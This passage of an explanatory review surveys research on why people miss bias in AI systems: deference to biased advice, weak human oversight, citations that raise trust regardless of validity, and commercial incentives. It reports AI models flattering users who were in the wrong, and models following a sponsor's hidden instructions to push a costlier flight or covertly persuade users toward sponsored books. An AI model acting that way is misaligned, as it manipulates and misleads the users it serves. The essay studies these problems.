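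Glickman and Sharot found a similar drift in a social judgement. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race. In an experiment, 100 people repeatedly looked at six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Those who were shown the AI's images chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing them and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%.

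Participants knew that an AI had made the images, but nobody saw the same images credited to a human photographer. The result therefore doesn't show that trust in AI caused the change, because a company brochure full of pictures of White men might have had the same effect.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop receiving its advice. Participants learned to diagnose an invented disease by checking whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on samples with a 40/60 mix of colours, where it was always wrong. This error was systematic but not a social bias, since the "patients" were not assigned to any social group.

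The task was easy for people working alone, who misclassified only 6% of the 40/60 samples in the second experiment, which had 199 participants. Those with the AI misclassified 35%. After the researchers removed the AI, people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never used it. They also leaned towards the AI's error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified. This suggests that they had learned a wrong rule rather than just being slow to start paying attention again.

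Doing the task alone first didn't protect people from the AI's bias. In the third experiment, participants who started unaided misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples, and then 37% once they had the AI's help. Those who used the AI first misclassified 37% with it and then 33% without it.

All these tests took place soon after people used the system, and Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long such effects last. If they last, they could make bias harder to notice, because someone who has come to picture financial managers as White men has less reason to be surprised when the next set of images looks the same.

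### Did people miss the bias?

Wilson and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any bias, so we can't know from their results how many missed it. The design also gave participants little chance to notice, because each saw only one scenario with severe advice. An unbiased system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose two of the same race one time in three, so a participant who saw two White men recommended had only weak evidence of bias.

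Following the advice also seemed harmless. The candidates were about equally qualified and participants had to leave one out, so a recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie, and any single choice was defensible. The harm appeared only when the researchers added up the choices. In the German hiring experiment, by contrast, participants could see that equally qualified applicants had different scores, and they changed the biased algorithm's scores more than the fair one's.

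Some participants probably weren't trying very hard. They received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, whichever candidates they chose. In 345 of the 2,300 scenarios (15%), they picked the unqualified candidate, whose résumé was for a different job and whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded those scenarios, but inattention probably affected some of the remaining ones too. The four-minute limit, chosen to match the pace of real résumé screening, would have made careless choices more likely.

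People who thought little of the advice still followed it in some cases. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when severe advice went against those candidates than with no advice. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe advice fitted racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them.

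Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped bias was more obvious. If so, these participants may have recognised a familiar kind of discrimination and discounted it, but missed the same bias in an unfamiliar direction. Or they may have noticed both and been more willing to follow advice that helped minority candidates. The analysis was exploratory, and participants gave only one rating after seeing all three kinds of advice, so a low rating doesn't show what they thought of the severe advice in particular.

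Vicente and Matute asked people whether they had noticed errors. In their second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI said they had, and in the third, 80.7% of all participants did. In the third experiment, participants who reported noticing errors must still have followed some of the wrong recommendations. The overall error rate was 37%, so even if everyone who noticed nothing had followed every wrong recommendation, the rest must have followed at least 22% of them.

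Some people may have noticed the AI's errors only near the end, after making most of their own mistakes. Some may have seen that the AI was sometimes wrong without realising that it was always wrong about the same kind of sample. Others may have doubted their own eyes and deferred to it. In the terms used for social bias, the first two are failures to notice, and the third is a failure to judge or act.

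The link with trust was also inconsistent. In the first two experiments, people who made more of the same errors as the AI considered it more accurate and had more confidence in AI in healthcare (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6). In the third, there was no link. The earlier correlations may not mean that trust caused the errors. Participants gave these ratings after the task, and those who had agreed with the AI's wrong answers would naturally think it was accurate.

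People may also fail to notice how a system has changed their judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the biased algorithm had increased the bias in their estimates by as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

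### Wrong answers and high confidence

Users have to feel some doubt before they can question a machine's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to an AI removes that doubt. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following it couldn't be a sensible way to save effort.

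In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In pooled data from the three later experiments, when accuracy earned no reward, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

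People using the AI were also more confident in their answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, when no rewards were offered, people working alone averaged 29.6 out of 100 and people with the AI averaged 75.9. Some of this gap arose because people working alone said "I don't know" more often and presumably gave low ratings when they did. But even if all those ratings were zero, the average confidence of people working alone in their remaining answers would have been only about 36.

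People consulted the AI less and overruled it more when they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, these payments raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. People without the AI got 27% right with or without payments. Low stakes therefore explain part of the deference in such experiments but not most of it, although 10 cents is a much smaller stake than a job or a loan.

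Marcoccia and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had seen one, or mistook fluent writing for knowledge. Participants' confidence may also have been reasonable, because nobody had told them that the AI would fail. Film trivia differs greatly from social bias, but if people stop doubting even answers they could look up, they are unlikely to question a recommendation that looks fair on its own and is biased only as part of a pattern.

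### The limits of a human reviewer

Many organisations and regulators rely on people to catch machines' mistakes. The EU's AI Act includes human oversight among its safeguards. According to a 2024 survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

A reviewer reduces a system's bias only by overruling unfair recommendations more often than fair ones. Suppose 20 of a hiring tool's 100 recommendations are unfair, and a manager overrules 45 of the 100. If the manager is no better than chance at spotting the unfair ones, about 9 of the overruled recommendations will be unfair and 36 will be fair, even though 45 overrulings look like vigorous oversight.

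A European Commission study suggests that users may take on the bias of the systems they rely on. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. In a summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

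These professionals seem to have deferred much less than the participants in the résumé experiment. If each decision had two options, someone who ignored the AI would still have agreed with it about half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Reviewers can therefore pass on the machine's bias by copying it, or apply their own bias by ignoring the machine, even when it is fairer than they are.

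Some reviewers may also see a problem and decide that it isn't theirs to fix. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Telling such people to watch for bias would achieve little unless their employer also told them when to overrule the system.

People may scrutinize a more accurate system less. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older field experiment with 181 professional recruiters and nearly 8,000 résumés, argues that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI improves. A recruiter who finds nothing wrong in 50 recommendations will probably read the next one less carefully. This is especially a problem for social bias, because a system can be accurate for most applicants and still treat one group unfairly.

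Human reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the AI Act was final, cited child-welfare experts in Britain who had done so. But it also cited cases in policing, medicine and criminal sentencing where human oversight had failed to prevent discrimination, and argued that the law should require tests of that oversight. A social worker may know facts about a family that contradict a mistaken warning, but a recruiter who reads one biased recommendation may have nothing to compare it with.

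Wilson and colleagues don't recommend removing people from these decisions, because people can take responsibility and adapt to unusual cases. But they warn that systems with a human reviewer often receive less scrutiny than systems that decide alone. Judging by these experiments, the lighter scrutiny is a mistake, because a reviewer may leave the bias in place while making the decision look safer.

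A better rule would require a company to show that its reviewers reduce bias. The company could mix known unfair recommendations with fair ones in the reviewers' normal work, and report how often they overruled each kind. It would also need to compare the final decisions across social groups, because a reviewer who rejects a biased recommendation can still replace it with a biased decision of their own.

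## Do hidden sources conceal bias, and does showing them help?

A chatbot may draw on a dozen web pages that disagree with each other and still give the user a single answer that hides the disagreement. Users can't see which pages it left out, so they can easily miss a bias in the selection. *Source disclosure* is meant to help by showing users what an answer is based on, such as the pages it cites or the data that trained the model. In experiments, disclosure often made people trust the machine more, and in the largest one fake references raised trust as much as real ones. Few people open the sources in everyday use, and opening them wouldn't show what the system had left out.

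### When users could see the whole list

Search engines show their sources, but users have to take the order on trust. In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they searched Google. In one version, the researchers secretly reversed the first ten results. Students looked at the reversed lists more carefully but still favoured links near the top, even when the short descriptions showed that these were less relevant. They also succeeded less often at their search tasks.

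Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) drew attention to social bias in search rankings. Around 2010, Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography among the top results. She argued that people treat a search engine like a neutral library, although the company that runs it makes its money from advertising. Anyone who typed in those words could notice the bias, but bias is harder to notice in a ranking that merely puts men first.

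Image searches show many results together, so users can see a pattern across them. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared search results with US employment figures. Women made up 11% of the people in the pictures for "CEO" but 27% of actual chief executives. When the researchers changed the share of women in a set of pictures, viewers' estimates of how many women did the job shifted slightly in the same direction. People also gave better ratings to results that matched the stereotype, so they may judge a set of results to be good even when it exaggerates the stereotype.

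Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched for images of a "person" in 37 countries and found more men in the results in countries with greater gender inequality. They then asked Americans about obscure jobs such as peruker, or wig-maker. Participants at first thought a man was more likely to do these jobs. Those who then saw image results that were about 90% men still thought so, while those who saw an even split did not.

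As with the AI-made pictures of financial managers, nobody saw the same images credited to a person, so the change may not depend on trust in the machine. A skew is also easier to notice in a grid of faces than in a written answer, because viewers can count the faces.

### From ten links to one answer

Suppose someone asks why fewer women than men become surgeons. A page of search results might list a hospital's press release, a study of discrimination in surgical training and a column about what women prefer. The reader can see who published each one and that they disagree. A chatbot might turn them into a paragraph saying that women tend to prefer other specialties. The reader then loses the explanation based on discrimination, along with the ranking, which gave some idea of which pages the system rated most relevant.

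When users can't see where a claim came from, they may also lose a reason to doubt it. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a candidate for the US Senate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt argues that chatbots can give such claims credibility that no social media post could.

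Chatbots start selecting information when they write their search queries, before they read any sources. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models the same question about each of 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Each model wrote its own web searches, received a list of pages, read some of them and cited a handful. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and rarely for polls. A voter who saw only the citations couldn't tell which topics the model hadn't searched for.

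Citations are also an incomplete record of the pages a model visited. Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, compared the relevant pages that models visited with the pages they cited. Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten and left about five uncited. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its answers, and GPT-4o gave none in 25%. These are older models, but anyone who audits a chatbot by its links still faces this problem. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a full record of what the system retrieved. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that a displayed link may also fail to support the sentence it follows.

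A user who asks only one chatbot also can't tell how different another's sources would have been. When two of the models in the election study got the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources. Even the same search engine can give different kinds of results when a search is repeated. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Hu and colleagues repeated Google searches and found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether an AI summary appeared.

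Many users never made much use of the list of search results, so it is easy to exaggerate what they have lost. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary search result in only 15% of visits when the page had no AI summary, and in 8% when it had one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since they appear more often for full questions, which a short answer may settle.

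### Do citations make an answer more believable?

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the effect of adding references to an answer without changing its text. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions about public affairs, such as whether immigration takes jobs from US citizens. Some participants saw the answers without references, and others saw them with references that were randomly assigned to be either valid or wrong (for example, invented or broken).

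References made people more trusting of the answers and more willing to share them. Invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones did. In signal detection terms, we would expect this if references raised people's threshold for doubting an answer without helping them tell well-supported answers from badly supported ones.

References clearly raised trust for three of the nine questions, which were about jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and inflation. They did not clearly raise it for the others, which included immigration and gun control, perhaps because people had firmer opinions on some of those subjects. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology.

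The experiment measured trust by combining ratings of whether an answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Adding links to a fixed text can't make it less biased or more complete, so if the links led participants to rate it as either, that would have been a direct sign of false reassurance. Li and Aral report only the combined score, so we don't know whether the links had this effect.

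Participants trusted the same text less when they thought AI had written it than when they thought it came from an ordinary search, so a general faith in machines doesn't explain the result. This difference is less secure than the effect of references, because its significance changed in one of the researchers' checks. People seem to have been somewhat wary of AI answers at first, and the links made them less wary.

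In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. The answers came with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants saw citations relevant to the answer, while others saw citations the researchers had picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

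ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then put the answer into Google and attached the top results, so even the relevant citations were not the answer's sources. Pages found this way will tend to agree with the answer, including any bias in it. If a company added citations like this, users could check every link and find support for a stereotype each time.

The two experiments gave different results on whether bad references raise trust as much as good ones, possibly because an invented reference can look relevant, while a link about football under an answer about tax looks wrong to anyone who reads the address. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants saw the address only when they moved the mouse over the citation. When they did this and the citation was random, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73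 out of 10). The comparison is rough because few people looked.

### Who opens the sources?

Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%), and checking required only moving the mouse. On Google itself, Pew Research Center found that when a page had an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

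People can check much more often when an interface makes it easy. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a prompt and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. The researchers also assigned each person to one of four designs:

- no means of checking the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
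- a button that checked the answer against evidence, which participants could ignore
- the same kind of button, which participants had to click to continue

The conversational style made people find the false information more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to a weaker negative machine heuristic, meaning that people stopped thinking of the limits of machines because a chatty assistant seemed less mechanical. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the option, and that trust fell only among people who clicked, so the warning icon alone wasn't enough to lower it.

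People who choose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, so some of their lower trust may not be due to the tool. The compulsory button is a fairer test because those participants had no choice. The high rate of checking is probably partly due to the setting. Participants had one answer to consider and believed they were helping to test a product, whereas people using Google usually want to get on with something else.

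The tool also suited the problem, because a button can show whether evidence supports a claim about ginger and chemotherapy. But if a health assistant gives accurate advice about heart attacks and describes only the symptoms typical in men, every sentence may pass the check despite the omission.

Trust also affects who checks an answer. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an answer at once to find out which matter. Prompts to verify an answer didn't make people more likely to verify it, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. Participants who doubted the information were more likely to check it. Yazan (2026) found that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and little on the answer itself. Some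 people checked regardless of context, and others trusted by default.

These results support part of the claim that trust hides bias, because people who trust a system more seem to check it less. But most of the evidence is correlational. Ding and colleagues found that people who looked at citations trusted the answers less, which could mean that doubt led them to look or that the citations lowered their trust. Clicks are also an ambiguous measure of checking. In the experiment by Li and Aral, people with more trust in the AI clicked on its results more but spent less time on them. They may have been following up something that interested them rather than checking it.

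If people open sources mainly because they doubt an answer, showing sources will mostly help those who were already suspicious. People who trust the system too much will see the links, feel reassured and leave them unopened.

### Which sources do chatbots choose?

Checking citations one at a time can also mislead users about the whole set. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports on the sources that chatbots used when they checked political claims. A rating service classed nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible, so a user who looked up any one of them would almost always have found a respectable outlet, yet the mix leaned to the political left. The researchers couldn't say whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the supply of articles on the web.

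Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found a similar pattern in more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. News citations came mostly from a few outlets and leaned strongly liberal, though the systems rarely cited sources of low credibility. The data came from a website where users compare two AI answers and pick the one they prefer, so Yang could test whether the sources affected their choices. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources made a significant difference to users' satisfaction. Users may have ignored the sources or seen them and not minded.

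The kinds of sources AI systems cite vary with the questions people ask. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) analysed the websites cited by four AI search systems and found that 59.1% appeared only once, while a small number appeared repeatedly. Government sites received a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites, and few news outlets were among those 25. By contrast, when answering questions about foreign policy, four chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT 35% of the time, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

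Some people now build websites mainly for chatbots to read. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited an obscure voter guide called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man controls the site, which he built with AI.

Other sites pass for local newspapers. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT was picking up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a case in which NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. A voter who opened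 the link would have found what looked like an ordinary local news story, but the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about that candidate. The voter would have had to look at the rest of the site to notice the slant.

All these examples concern political slant, which isn't social bias. A set of sources could under-represent women or Black people in the same way even if each page looked respectable on its own, and someone would have to count across the whole set to find out. Audits of chatbots' sources have mostly counted outlets and political leanings.

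### Showing people the training data

Disclosure can also cover the examples a model learned from. In the emotion-reader experiments, most people who saw racially skewed photographs reported no bias. Chen and Sundar had earlier tested a different kind of disclosure with a similar system, showing 430 people a sample of photographs with labels such as "happy" or "sad". For some participants all the labels were right, and for others half were wrong. Some participants then saw how the system performed on two white and two Black people. In the biased version, it read both white faces correctly and misread both Black faces.

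People who saw accurate labels found the training data much more credible. The table shows how this perceived credibility related to their trust in the system's competence, rated from 1 to 7. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| How credible the data seemed | Saw no results | Saw unbiased results | Saw biased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
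| Medium | 4.87 | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

The advantage of credible data all but disappeared once people saw the system fail on Black faces, but the researchers also asked whether people would act on the system's readings. Those who found the data credible were still more willing to, even after they had seen the biased results. Participants could therefore judge the system to be biased and remain ready to use it. Chen and Sundar suggest that some may have taken two wrong answers for a one-off mistake. (Participants only stated their willingness, and the researchers randomised the labels, not how credible people found them.)

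Accurate labels aren't evidence of racial balance, because every label can be right in a set of photographs that contains only white faces. Participants who trusted the system more after seeing accurate labels had learned something true about the data, but they couldn't infer from it whether the system would work equally well for everyone.

Cues that the data or its labellers were racially diverse are more relevant to bias, but they also reassure people. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* attributes this to a mental shortcut, in which people assume that a diverse-looking sample represents everyone. The researchers also invited some participants to give feedback, which gave them a greater sense of control. That sense of control was associated with more willingness to rely on the system. Chen and Sundar cite earlier work in which people who expected a system to be fair trusted it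 more, even after seeing biased results.

Users are right to find diverse data reassuring if such data make a system fairer. How reassured they should be depends on how much more often fair systems carry the cue than unfair ones. Suppose half of all hiring tools are fair, and that 90% of the fair ones and 80% of the unfair ones can truthfully display a "diverse training data" badge. Of the tools with the badge, 90 / (90 + 80), or about 53%, are fair, so a user who was undecided should become only slightly more confident that a tool is fair on seeing its badge. If the badge makes the user feel sure, it has caused over-trust even though it is true.

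Sundar seems aware of the problem, since in Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence* he calls for designs that "inform users and make them think rather than persuade them". Experiments that measure only whether trust rises can't show whether a disclosure made people think or just persuaded them. Researchers would need to show people the disclosure for both fair and unfair systems and see whether trust rises only for the fair ones.

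### Showing what is missing

A citation lets users check the claim it is attached to. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for ten pioneers of computing and receives ten men, each with an accurate link. The student could open all ten links without finding an error. To notice the bias, the student would need to know about people missing from the list, such as Grace Hopper, who helped develop early programming languages.

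The other designs researchers have tried don't provide this information either. When Li and Aral highlighted text that the AI was supposedly uncertain about, people trusted the answers less, even when green highlighting also marked the parts it was confident about. This might make users more careful in general, but a model can be confident about all ten men. Li and Aral also showed some participants Google's explanation of how its AI answers work. This had no effect on trust on average, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. Its claim that the system used "high quality web results" is another reassurance that doesn't depend on the answer.

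Chen and Sundar cite research by Anik and Bunt, who found that showing users the demographics of training data can help them identify bias. A figure such as "90% white" may work better than rows of photographs because users don't have to count and can compare the figure with the population. No participant in the emotion-reader experiments was given such a figure.

Asking a second chatbot might show users some of the competing sources that the first one left out. Yazan found that people who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers, while those who used traditional web search did not. This may be because people who ask twice are more careful. The approach also fails when systems share a bias. The providers that Yang studied cited different news outlets, but their citations had the same political lean.

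Companies can also go back to giving users a list of links. According to CyberScoop, Google replaced its written AI summaries with links for election questions in its private browsing mode in February 2026. Users can then see rival sources again, but in a ranked order that they tend to follow.

A more direct design would show the pages a chatbot read but didn't use, or how many of its sources were by or about women. Researchers could test it by giving people skewed and balanced answers, with either the ordinary citations or this extra information, and asking what each answer had left out. But the list of unused pages would omit anything the chatbot's searches had missed. To show those gaps, the designer would need an outside standard, such as an independent list of computing pioneers, and that list could be missing the same women.

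## How do producers' incentives affect bias and users' suspicion of it?

The producer of an AI system (the company or person who builds, owns or pays for it) can gain from biased answers. Advertisers pay for attention, users return to a chatbot that agrees with them, and an owner may want to spread their opinions. Producers also have little commercial reason to look for harm to groups too small to affect their revenue. Users often miss the resulting bias. Learning about a producer's motive makes people harder to persuade, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at telling biased answers from fair ones.

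### Advertising

In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page argued against funding search engines with advertising. One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Someone about to buy a phone might want to read it, but a search company that sold adverts to phone companies would have a reason to rank it lower.

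Chatbots are expensive to run, and some of their makers have turned to advertising to fund them. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The adverts are labelled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they don't influence it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that separate systems choose the adverts and write the replies. Google sells adverts in its AI search results, while Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of them, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records.

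Users have to take such promises on trust. They can't check whether a company has subtly adjusted its answers to favour a product, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The bias may also come from a company that users have never thought about. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) notes that more than 10,000 websites run chatbots from outside suppliers. The site's owner can instruct the chatbot to steer customers, who see its fluent advice but not the instructions.

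Many models follow such instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights, with a mild suggestion to favour the sponsor's. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. According to figures quoted by the marketing company Goodie, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request for a table overcame the sponsor's influence in twelve models, though this helps only users who think to ask for one.

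To find out whether people notice, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked one by chance. Afterwards, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias.

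| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. People chose sponsored options more than twice as often when the chatbot was told to persuade them, and the labels didn't significantly reduce those choices.

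Only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias, but those who did named the right books about 80% of the time. Most failures to identify the sponsored books therefore came from people who reported no bias at all. Some of them will have noticed nothing. Others, especially those who saw the labels, may have noticed the promotion but scored zero because they considered it ordinary advertising. The study had no group without sponsored books, so we can't tell how often people would have reported bias in a neutral system.

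Users were more likely to choose the sponsored books when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. A user could check each description and find nothing false in it. A chatbot that described men's job applications warmly and women's flatly would be hard to catch for the same reason.

In an older experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers embedded adverts in a chatbot's answers. Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those asked about the "sponsored" icon hadn't noticed it.

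Advertising is socially biased when it treats groups differently, not when it steers everyone towards the same expensive flight. This bias can arise without anyone intending it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper about skewed delivery of adverts, cites a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker. They ran an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Showing adverts to young women cost more because other advertisers also wanted to reach them, so a system that kept costs down showed it to more men.

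Early signs suggest that ChatGPT delivers adverts unevenly. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit in which Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 adverts. Accounts associated with poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get adverts. The odds fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, so an account from an area with a median $50,000 higher would have had roughly 64% lower odds. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out. They also couldn't determine what caused the income gap.

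### Pleasing the user

Companies also earn money by keeping users happy, which can reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models available in 2025. The models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, the models said the writer was not at fault.

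In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disagreed with them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The researchers argue that companies therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, and that training models on users' ratings can increase it. But complaints from users can limit how much flattery is commercially worthwhile. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it was too sycophantic.

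Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair", but they used such words about equally often for the chatbot that disagreed with them, so flattery doesn't seem to explain the impression of objectivity. Neither chatbot was neutral, since each one's verdict was set in advance. The researchers had told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. This fits the idea that users expect machines to be impartial, although the study had no comparison group who thought they were talking to a person.

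Agreement can make a prejudice look neutral in a similar way. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how to fill a job that involves travel, and mentions that mothers tend to cancel at the last minute. A sycophantic chatbot replies that reliability is a legitimate concern and suggests questions to ask women at the interview. The answer is measured and contains no insult, but the chatbot has accepted the claim about mothers without asking whether fathers cancel too. Because the manager regards the claim as fact, the answer seems neutral, while one that challenged the claim would seem to take sides.

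The bias blind spot makes this worse, because the manager would have to recognise the prejudice as her own before she could see it in the answer. Comparing answers with a colleague might help. If he told the same chatbot that fathers were the unreliable ones and it agreed with him too, they could both see that it had no evidence for either claim.

Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels rather than prejudice, so the example goes beyond their evidence. But one of their exploratory results supports it, because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. In a conversation about a social group, the missing point of view would be that of the people being judged.

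### Groups too small to affect the average

User ratings are also a poor way to find harm to a minority. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users are satisfied. An update makes the chatbot condescending to a group that makes up 2% of users, and satisfaction in that group falls to 60%, but it rises to 91% among the other 98%. Overall satisfaction still rises, to about 90.4%. A company that chose between versions by average rating would release the update.

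Ratings from the majority may not help the minority. In the study by Kay and colleagues, people preferred stereotyped image results, and in Yang's study, slanted news sources didn't noticeably affect satisfaction. A producer who relies on ratings could therefore be rewarded for showing stereotypes and would hear few complaints about slanted sources.

Breaking the ratings down by group would reveal the problem in the example, but companies often don't know their users' race or other characteristics. *Into the Unknown* addresses this difficulty for advertising. Collecting such data raises privacy concerns, and the findings could embarrass the company or be used against it in court. But lawsuits and bad publicity also give companies a reason to look for bias, and some do test their own systems. Amazon found the bias in its recruiting tool and scrapped the tool. There is little direct evidence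 on the net effect of these pressures, so the claim that incentives lead to bias in this way rests more on economic reasoning than on measurement.

### The owner's views

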